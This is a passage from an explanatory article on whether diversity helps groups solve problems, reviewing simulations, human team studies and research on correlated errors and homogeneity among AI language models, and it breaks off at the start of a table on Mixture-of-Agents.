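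In one experiment, all the agents searched in the same way, but each began with one of five solutions. When agents with the same starting solution were placed together in blocks of twenty, the network did worst at first and best in the end. Mixing the starting solutions let a mediocre one spread quickly and replace others that might have led to better ones.

In another experiment, Gomez and Lazer gave the agents two different search methods, and mixing the two kinds of agent helped throughout. The average score was 0.95 out of a possible 1 when the two kinds alternated around the ring, compared with 0.47 when they sat in two blocks of fifty. An agent could often improve a solution on which its neighbour was stuck. So a research organisation might keep teams with rival ideas apart for a time, but put people with different methods in the same team.

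All of those agents wanted the same solution. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan, 2024) instead simulates 1,000 agents who differ in how much they can get out of each solution. The paper compares them to a team in which an analyst does best with a mathematical problem and a linguist with a problem about language. On simple tasks, diverse populations always took longer than uniform ones. On complex tasks, they ended with lower scores than uniform populations when each agent had about four contacts, but higher scores when each had about forty.

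A likely reason is that a decent solution spreads fast through a uniform, well-connected population, and everyone stops searching. When people need different things, they reject copies that don't suit them and keep looking. But Baumann and colleagues measured success by averaging what each agent obtained for itself. The number of contacts mattered much less when they looked only at the best result in the population. Their findings therefore apply better to a field where people pursue separate projects than to a race for one answer.

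### Assigning people to different work

Muldoon's review *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* attributes many of the benefits of divided labour to diversity among the people who do it. The ten researchers could get much of this benefit without it. Suppose they are identical in knowledge, skill, values and interests:

| How they choose | Researchers on each method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
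| Everyone follows the evidence | 10 and 0 | 0.699 |
| Each draws lots, with a 40% chance of the second method | Varies | 0.795 on average |
| Everyone competes for the prize | 7 and 3 | 0.801 |
| A manager assigns them | 6 and 4 | 0.806 |

Even the lottery achieves most of the gain without any discussion. The researchers would also split six and four without a manager if they all wanted the community to succeed and chose one after another, each joining the method where one more person would help most.

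In real communities, institutions can help spread effort. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that institutions inside and outside science affect how scientists divide their labor, so the division doesn't depend only on the unplanned effects of individual choices. Developers have even more control over AI agents, which they can assign to different tasks or reward for diverging from one another.

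Passions divide effort less precisely than any of these arrangements. Six researchers might happen to love the first method and four the second, but nothing guarantees that split. If nine of the ten preferred the second, the community's chance of success would fall to 0.61, lower than if everyone had followed the evidence. Enthusiasm also spreads from person to person, so a fashionable topic may attract far more people than it needs. In a team that has to agree on one product, strong and conflicting passions may be a burden. Researchers have studied this possibility in start-ups.

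### Options that nobody has listed

All the arrangements in the table start with a list of two methods, and a manager needs a good estimate of how promising each one is. Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, argues that Kitcher, Strevens, and Weisberg and Muldoon all assume we can predict the content of future research, and proposes funding projects by lottery instead. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, likewise note that people usually credit the priority rule with distributing scientists among "pre-existing research programs".

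A funding lottery avoids the need to predict which proposals will succeed, but it can only choose among the proposals it receives, and identical researchers would tend to propose the same things. In the invented example, no number of people using the two known methods could raise the chance of success above 0.82, because there is an 18% chance that both methods are dead ends. Suppose one of the ten people is interested in an obscure branch of chemistry and finds a third method there. It is no more promising than the second, and its chance of working doesn't depend on whether the other two work. With six people on the first method, three on the second and one on the third, the chance of success is 0.84.

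Polanyi doubted that any central authority could plan research well. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared scientists to people assembling a large jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest when each watches the others and adds a piece wherever a new opening appears. A director would have to know the picture already to assign the pieces in advance.

Identical researchers could also search for new options by following the mavericks' rule of avoiding places where others have been, but a new area is not always worth visiting. Weisberg and Muldoon point out that true findings are easy to come by and many are of little interest. In their simulation, a scientist can at least tell whether findings are becoming more significant. Where early results give no such guidance, a researcher needs another reason to choose one unexplored question over thousands of others, and Polanyi thought passion provides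 it. Unusual experience could provide it too, so the argument favours people who differ in some way but does not show that they must differ in their passions.

A manager can assign someone to an unpopular method, but it is harder to make them persist with it. If the method fails, she may not know whether the method was bad or the researcher was lazy. The Research on Research Institute's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* describes an economic model of this problem, in which rewards that encourage effort push scientists towards safe projects that will produce visible results. Someone who loves a risky project will work on it with less supervision and less reward.

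The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to prove that no force could move the continents. A scientist who was seeking a prize and trusted those calculations would have worked on something else. Kitcher thinks it was better for geology that du Toit and a few others continued, even if it was unreasonable of them.

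Enthusiasts can also persist with ideas that turn out to be wrong. The chemist Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory long after most of his colleagues had given it up, and Kuhn considered him unreasonable for it. Kitcher replies that Priestley did the community no harm by giving the theory every last chance. The other chemists could work with oxygen without his agreement.

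## What studies of human groups have found

Chemists could carry on without Priestley's agreement, but the members of a team usually have to deliver one product together. Psychologists and management researchers have compared thousands of such teams, and they mostly report correlations between some feature of a team and its performance. Suppose both follow bell curves and have correlation *r*. If we pick two teams at random, the one that scores higher on the feature will also perform better with probability

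1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the arcsine in radians. That is 50% for a correlation of 0, 53% for 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5. A hospital choosing between two committees would therefore gain little from knowing about a feature whose correlation with performance is 0.1.

### Whether some groups are good at everything

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average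 correlation of 0.28. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members each, gave a similar result. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second.

Those percentages are weaker evidence for a single factor than they seem. If *k* tasks all have correlation *r* with one another, a single factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* of the variation, which is 42% for five tasks with a correlation of 0.28. But the figure would be 20% even if the five tasks were unrelated, and chance correlations in a small sample could raise that to about 28%.

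The better evidence is that a group's score on the factor predicted how well it did on a new task. In the first study, the new task was a game of checkers against a computer. Success at checkers had a correlation of 0.52 with the group's score and only 0.18 with its members' average intelligence. Both correlations are very uncertain, though, because the study had only 40 groups. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.25 to 0.72 for the group's score and from −0.14 to 0.47 for average intelligence.

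Woolley and colleagues found that groups tended to score higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), took more equal turns in conversation (0.41), and included more women (0.23). The last correlation arose largely because women did better on the eyes test, and it concerned the proportion of women, not how evenly the sexes were mixed. None of these three factors measures how much members differ in knowledge, method or values.

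Other psychologists doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and found that it explained little of the variation in performance on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried. Such groups would do badly at everything, which would make the tasks look related even if they drew on separate abilities. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support this explanation.

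Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, partly defend the collective intelligence factor. They calculate that it explains about 30% of the variation in a typical group task, and point out that the general factor in a respected individual intelligence test explained no more in one of their samples. But they report that every attempt by researchers independent of Woolley to reproduce the factor failed at least in part, while every attempt by her and her collaborators succeeded. In eight samples (857 groups), nearly all from Woolley's collaborators, the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on outside tasks, about half the original figure for checkers.

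The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. The best predictor of a group's score was how its members worked together, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that Riedl and colleagues used only their own studies and left out published ones that mostly reached different conclusions. In their own experiment with 29 student groups, too few to settle the matter, two factors fitted better than one. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a dataset of the same size as the 2021 one and found strong support for three factors arranged in a hierarchy.

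Whether collective intelligence is one factor or several, how a group works and how skilled its members are seem to matter more than its mix of people. An organiser who wants a better committee might start by making sure that two members don't do all the talking.

### Different ways of thinking

*The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* (Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues, 2019) directly examined cognitive diversity in 98 of the teams from Woolley's earlier research. A questionnaire measured how far each of the 337 members thought in words, in whole images or in spatial relations between parts. Teams with moderate differences in thinking style had the highest general scores. Teams whose members thought alike did worse, and so did teams whose members thought very differently, perhaps because they struggled to understand one another.

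Researchers often cite this result as evidence for an ideal amount of diversity, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between diversity and the general score was −0.06, so a straight-line analysis would have found almost no relationship. Allowing for a curve raised the share of variation explained from 37% to 40%, and team size accounted for most of the explained variation. The study did assign members to teams at random, so the result can't be due to people choosing teammates who thought as they did.

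The teams also played ten rounds of a game in which each member secretly chose a number from 0 to 40. Members earned the most if everyone chose 40, but anyone who chose 40 lost money if a teammate chose 0. Teams with high general scores improved faster from round to round. Aggarwal and colleagues infer that too much diversity slows learning by lowering the general score, although diversity had almost no correlation with learning (−0.05).

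A larger experiment was more like the example of Anna and Ben, whose step sizes were their rules for finding a better rota. In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) asked 1,200 people to assign imaginary students to rooms. The students valued the rooms differently, and some students could not share a room or live next door to each other. People tended to use one of two methods. "Optimizers" put every student in their favourite room and then dealt with the conflicts, while "resolvers" dealt with the conflicts first.

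Almaatouq and co-workers then formed 196 groups of three from people whose skill and method they already knew. All the groups had the same objective, the highest total score. Groups with both optimizers and resolvers did not score significantly higher than groups with only one kind. Members' average skill mattered most. Its effect was about two and a half times that of differences in skill and three times that of members' ability to read emotions.

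This is evidence against a simple reading of "diversity trumps ability", but it does not refute Hong and Page. Their random groups had about eleven step sizes, while these groups had at most two methods, and a single person could easily switch between them. The positive effect of differences in skill may arise simply because, when two groups have the same average skill, the more varied one usually has a better best member, who can correct the others' mistakes.

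Almaatouq and colleagues also tried to predict the scores of groups they had not used to fit their models. The four features they set out to study accounted for 24% of the variation in those scores. The best of 100 models that used more information accounted for 45%, which left more than half unexplained even though the task took ten minutes and the members had been carefully measured.

### Information that only one person has

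Suppose the hospital committee's three members are choosing between a fast lane, which has six advantages, and a second desk, which has three. Each member knows all three advantages of the desk but only two of the fast lane's, with no overlap between members. Before they talk, they all prefer the desk, by three advantages to two. If they pooled what they know, they would all prefer the fast lane, by six to three. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

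Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a method for testing whether groups pool what their members know in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every member had read all the evidence, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. When each member had read only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups did.

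Chance explains part of this failure, as Stasser and Titus later argued. If each member mentions any given fact with probability *p*, a fact known to *n* members comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.3 on the hospital committee, an advantage of the desk, which all three members know, has a 66% chance of coming up, while an advantage of the fast lane, which only one knows, has a 30% chance. After the discussion, each member knows on average 3.2 advantages of the fast lane and 3 of the desk. Much of the discussion has repeated facts they all knew, and the new facts barely outweigh their first impressions.

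*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. In a hidden profile, members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that some of them don't have. Groups facing one were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. Groups that brought out more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

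These are some of the strongest experiments on diversity, because the researchers created the difference themselves. They gave otherwise similar students different information sheets, so neither values nor personality can explain the result. But they also chose cases in which first impressions were wrong. In ordinary decisions, the facts everyone knows may often point to the right answer, and a group that discusses only those facts will do well enough. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how often real committees make this mistake.

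The most successful groups in the original experiment had no diversity of experience, since every member had read the same complete file. A hospital could likewise put what its night worker knows into a briefing for the whole committee.

When relevant facts are scattered among a group's members and nobody has compiled them, disagreement can help bring them out. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem with four candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups whose members favoured different candidates did better, even when nobody initially favoured the right one, partly because they discussed the evidence more thoroughly. Everyone in these groups wanted to hire the best person, so they differed in their instrumental preferences,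 not their values.

### Hundreds of work teams

Laboratory groups are usually strangers who meet once. The most complete evidence on teams at work comes from *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024). They searched for studies in 13 languages and combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They published their methods and predictions before collecting the data, which made it harder to select flattering results, and decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter.

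The last column of the table applies the formula from the start of this section:

| Kind of diversity | What the studies mostly measured | Average correlation with performance | How often the more diverse of two teams does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender and age | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Level of education and type of degree | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Length of service and role in the firm | 0.042 | 51.3% |
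| All kinds | | 0.024 | 50.8% |

All the averages are positive but far too small to help in choosing a team. The "cognitive" row is closer to a rough measure of diversity of experience. Readers can learn little from it about perspectives and heuristics, because two people with different degrees may still approach a problem in the same way.

The average correlation between diversity and team performance is near zero, but Wallrich and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22. At the top of that range, the more diverse of two teams would do better 57% of the time, and at the bottom, 45%. It is hard to predict which teams will benefit. Cognitive and job-related diversity was associated with better results when tasks were complex, as the theories predict, but none of the conditions the researchers had planned to test explained even 5% of the differences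 between results. It also made no significant difference whether studies measured variety or separation, the distinction drawn by Harrison and Klein.

Earlier reviews, which Wallrich and co-workers summarise, hint at where diversity might help. Stahl and co-workers found that cultural diversity correlated at 0.16 with creativity but −0.02 with performance in general. A review by Bowers and co-workers found that uniform teams did better on simple tasks and mixed teams on difficult ones, but it covered only 13 studies.

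Nearly all this evidence is correlational, and organisations don't form teams at random. Diversity will look less helpful than it is if a hospital gives its hardest problems to its most varied committees, and more helpful than it is if the hospital's most successful departments can attract people from everywhere. About 43% of the data concerns top management teams, whose performance is often measured by the whole company's results, such as profits, which depend on much besides the diversity of the team.

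People's ratings of performance made job-related diversity look better, and demographic diversity look worse, than objective measures did. The raters may have been reporting what they expected to see. Researchers' expectations may also have affected the results, since articles whose main hypothesis was about diversity reported stronger links than articles that only recorded it.

### Different values at work

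*Why Differences Make a Difference* (1999), by Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, is the best-known study of values in work groups and the research behind Stanford's warning about diversity of goals. Jehn and her co-authors studied 92 work groups in a household removals company and distinguished informational diversity (differences in education and role), social category diversity (differences in age and sex) and value diversity (disagreement about what the group's real task or goal should be).

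Groups with more informational diversity performed better, apparently because it led members to argue about the work. The benefit was greater when members had similar values. When their values differed, members were less satisfied, less committed to the group and more likely to want to leave. These results fit the idea that groups gain from different knowledge but need a shared objective to use it.

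The study covered only one company at one time. Jehn and her co-authors measured value diversity by asking workers how similar their group's values and goals were. Workers who had been quarrelling for other reasons may well have answered that they had little in common, in which case the conflict would have produced the apparent difference in values.

Studies that compare members' own answers about their values avoid this problem, and they find less harm. When Wallrich and colleagues left out studies of perceived diversity, differences in values had no significant correlation with performance, and the data ruled out an average correlation as large as 0.1 in either direction. They also cite a 2021 review of 94 studies by Triana and colleagues, which grouped values with personality and culture. These differences were associated with more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and poorer teamwork (−0.13),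 but had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01).

A team can have more conflict without getting worse results, because a small effect on teamwork has an even smaller effect on performance. Suppose the correlation between good teamwork and performance is 0.3. A correlation of −0.13 between diversity and teamwork would then lower performance by only 0.13 × 0.3, or about 0.04 on the same scale, and a small gain from extra ideas could cancel that. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that mixed values usually ruin a team or usually improve one.

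The most encouraging evidence that mixed values help a group comes from Wikipedia. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and co-workers analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much the editor contributed to conservative and to liberal articles, and a survey suggested that the estimates matched what editors said about themselves. Balanced teams of committed liberals and conservatives produced higher-quality articles than teams from one side. The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared for science. The mixed teams debated for longer, kept more closely to the subject and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often.

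This is consistent with the study of the removals company, because the two measured different things. Jehn and her co-authors asked whether people agreed about their own group's goal. Wikipedia's editors may want different governments, but they are all working on one article under rules that require a neutral point of view and reliable sources. An editor who wants to add a damaging claim about a politician has to find a source that an opponent can check. The rules give both editors the same standard of success, so a hostile opponent has a reason to look for errors.

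The study also can't separate the effect of values from that of knowledge. A conservative and a liberal have usually read different newspapers and know different objections, so an article may have improved because its editors had more sources between them. Editors also choose what to edit, so an important article may attract both more work and people from both sides. To isolate the effect of values, researchers would have to give politically opposed editors the same sources and assign them to articles at random.

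### Different passions in start-ups

Founders of a new company may all want it to succeed but love different parts of the work. One may enjoy inventing the product, another building up the business, and a third may like the idea but be less keen on the long hours. Researchers separately measure what each person is passionate about and how strong that passion is.

In *Entrepreneurial Passion Diversity in New Venture Teams* (2020), Eva de Mol and co-workers followed 107 start-up teams. Teams whose members differed in their passions performed worse, especially when they differed in intensity. The teams' average level of passion did not reliably predict their performance. A team whose members are all moderately passionate might therefore do better than one in which two founders are intensely passionate and the third is much less so.

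In an earlier study of 73 new-venture teams, *What's Love Got to Do With It?* (2019), Susana Santos and de Mol's co-author Melissa Cardon found that teams with shared passion tended to perform better. Research on personality fits this finding. A review by Peeters and co-workers, summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, found that teams whose members differed more in conscientiousness performed worse. The correlation was −0.24, one of the larger figures in this field, so uneven effort may harm teams more than different interests do.

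These findings do not show that differences in passion cause start-ups to fail. Founders choose one another, and one who sees the company in trouble may lose interest before the others do, so the trouble may cause the difference. Following teams over time makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The samples are also small and cover only the early stage, when a few people have to do nearly everything together. A larger company could let people with different passions work separately, with the inventor in a laboratory and the business builder in a sales department.

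These studies also compare teams with one another, whereas the case for varied passions in science concerned a whole community. If the founders of all 107 teams had shared a single passion, each team might have worked together more smoothly, but they might all have built the same product. An industry could benefit from companies with different passions even if each company did best when its own founders agreed.

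## How alike AI agents are in what they know and get wrong

A company's founders bring their own histories and passions, but a hospital that uses a team of AI agents to study its waiting times can choose how the agents differ. It therefore needs to know how much effect each choice has.

### Four ways to make agents differ

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to vary AI agents. The easiest is random sampling. A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text a probability and then using those probabilities to draw one at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Developers can make unlikely choices more common by raising a setting called temperature. A copy that makes an unlikely choice may escape a dead end where the other copies are stuck.

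Instructions can also produce differences between copies of a single base model. A developer who wants cognitive diversity might tell one copy to analyse a social crisis as an economist, who looks for incentives, and another as a political theorist, who looks for power and historical precedent.

The most expensive way to make agents less alike is to use different base models. Developers can train the models on different text, such as one on law and another on biology, or give them different architectures, meaning different mathematical designs. Most language models are transformers, but there are alternatives such as Mamba. Singer and Garzino Demo expect the errors of agents with different architectures to be much less correlated.

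A fourth way is to give agents different private information, memories and tools, much as people have different experiences. One of the hospital's agents could read the ambulance records while another searched the laboratory's database. If both ran on the same base model, they would still share its errors. Suppose half the variance of each agent's error comes from the base model and half from unrelated gaps in its own files. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and by the formula for the effective number of members, any number of such agents is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

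The "experts" in many current models are parts of one network, not separate thinkers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing mechanism sends each piece of text through a few of the network's many sub-networks, so only part of the network has to run. Singer and Garzino Demo explain that the experts learn together to reduce one overall measure of error and share the rest of the network. They all contribute to a single set of probabilities for the next piece of text, so no expert has its own answer that another could correct.

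Singer and Garzino Demo have a similar doubt about telling a model to criticise its own work. If its training data left out a chemical reaction, its criticism probably won't account for that reaction either.

### Many answers from one model

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that randomly sampling more answers from the same model adds little. It tested 15 small models on back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. On any one question, a model's repeated answers scattered almost independently around their average, but that average was often wrong, and repetition did not correct it. Across all questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones.

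Different models did better, but not by much. Their errors had a correlation of 0.59, at which thirty answers are worth 1.65 independent ones.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so Kim and co-workers looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They then counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

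| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose among wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

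Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by about seven percentage points on the first leaderboard and two on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen independently, 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but if one model underrated an applicant, the others were more likely to do so too.

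Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and shared mistakes with a measure that corrects for chance agreement:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near tie.

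Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other, and question difficulty explained little of this. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that using an alternative architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes differ, which weakens Singer and Garzino Demo's case for mixing architectures.

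Shared mistakes also make it harder for a team to recognise a good contribution. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark one another's answers without an answer key. One large Alibaba model marked 71% of a smaller Alibaba model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Meta model's, even though the Meta model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine models that acted as judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

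### How much agreement is too much

These studies may overstate how alike the models are. People who write exams often include a wrong option that matches a common mistake, and two test-takers might both choose it without having anything else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of "excess" agreement a researcher finds depends on how they assume independent models would answer, and on which models and questions they include.

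Mistakes in the answer key can also make accurate models appear to share errors. If 4% of the key is wrong and two models answer every question correctly, both will score 96% and appear to make the same errors. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

A team that relies on agreement should worry about tempting wrong answers as much as about shared training, since both lead its members to the same mistake. But to find out whether AI models are more alike than people, a researcher has to give the models and the people the same questions.

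In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and two models from the Claude and Gemini families forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At these correlations, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research. Some shared error is also unavoidable. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, everyone who correctly said 70% is wrong by the same amount.

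### Models of 2026

Newer models from rival companies still share many of their errors. Hossain and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the task of choosing the better of two answers. Each chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the errors of 15 models from nine families on a mixture of school-level and harder questions. The table converts both sets of correlations into effective numbers of members:

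| Source | Models | Average correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with two sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Chen | 15 models at all price levels | 0.46 | 2.0 |

The figure of 1.4 comes from only 400 pairs of answers and, given the uncertainty in the correlation, could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.6. The small models are worth more as a group, partly because there are more of them and partly because their errors are less alike. But they are much less accurate, choosing correctly only 63% of the time on average.

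Using models from different companies seems to add little independence. In Chen's data, the average correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them, and on a harder test the gap shrank to 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models with a common training history shared no more errors than models without one.

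The average correlation also doesn't measure how often every model is wrong at once. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. Some of the 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys, but if the failures were real, no team that chose among those models' answers could have solved them.

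Models still differ in what they know. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 98.4% of its questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Lucky guesses account for some of that gap. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a team of models might have trouble telling which member was right.

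### Answers to open questions

A group looking for ideas needs varied answers even when none of them is wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and gives detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every request 50 times. A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists on a scale where identical texts score 1.

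Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They found that even answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the measured similarity comes from the request itself. A smaller effect remains, because the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

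Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that models favour certain ideas. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study had human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers were much more alike than people's.

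Instructions can make the answers less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

### Similar and different partners

Difference can also make it harder for agents to understand each other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 open models in all 276 possible ways, including each model with itself. They measured how alike two models were internally by giving both the same texts and comparing the patterns of activity in their networks. Models from the same family were usually more alike than other pairs, but the least similar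 pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The most similar pairs guessed correctly about 66% more often than the least similar. Similar pairs also earned more in games where both players gained by cooperating. This fits Hong and Page's expectation that people with different perspectives might have trouble understanding each other.

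The two models in each pair shared ideas for a story, a biography, a haiku or the benefits of a holiday, and then each wrote its own version. Across ten attempts, less similar pairs produced more distinct results, but the quality of the results showed no trend with similarity. The study compared existing models without altering their similarity, so something else about the pairs could be responsible, though differences in family, size and exam scores did not explain the results.

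### What happens in a long conversation

Potter and co-workers' models exchanged ideas only once. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. The copies could see recent messages and search a memory of earlier ones, but received no outside information. Kong and colleagues ran three such conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

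When the text in each block of ten rounds was compared with the first ten, the difference in meaning rose at first and then levelled off. It averaged only 0.19 over the last 500 rounds, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated. The agents kept using new words, so a reader who looked only at vocabulary would have thought the conversation was still developing. In a separate comparison matched for topic and length, people in six Reddit discussions ranged more widely than the models did.

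Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, which cover all the ways of making agents differ except giving them different outside information:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature, raised from 0 to 2 | One model used 36 times as many different words, but its range of meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02 |
| Instructions, including personas based on well-known scholars | No consistent gain |
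| Three different base models in one conversation | No reliable gain |
| Memory, removed for one model | More varied words but a narrower range of meaning |
| Training that rewarded variety | Separate conversations became less alike, but largely because each repeated its own nonsense |

This is weaker evidence against the remedies than it may seem. Most conditions had only three conversations per model, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The mixed team also consisted of older models (GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4). Distance from the opening is an imperfect measure of new ideas, because a group can have many ideas while staying close to its opening subject.

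The conversation may narrow for reasons other than agents talking to each other, since a single model that kept reading and extending its own text showed the same early rise and levelling off. Kong and colleagues suggest that each round makes themes already in the conversation more likely to return. They examined one small model closely and found that some parts of its network picked up earlier sequences of text and made the model more likely to repeat them.

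The five models also stayed different from one another, each settling into its own range of subjects. After 1,000 rounds, a program trained to recognise their writing could still usually identify which model had produced a passage, and it was almost always right about Claude Sonnet 5.

Kong and colleagues interrupted some conversations with random material every 30 rounds, which made the range of meaning fluctuate but did not widen it for long. Random material gives agents nothing to learn, whereas the hospital's agents could return from each round with new ambulance records or the results of a trial. These experiments do not show whether those agents' ideas would narrow in the same way.

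## Whether mixed teams of AI agents perform better

The hospital wants its AI agents to shorten waits, so varied ideas are useful only if they lead to better results. Whether a team of different base models gets better results depends partly on what we compare it with.

### Choosing a fair comparison

In a method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models each answer a request and another model combines their answers into one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a mixture of open models outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, ran a similar mixture of six models, and also combined six answers from the best of the six:

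| Source of the final answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
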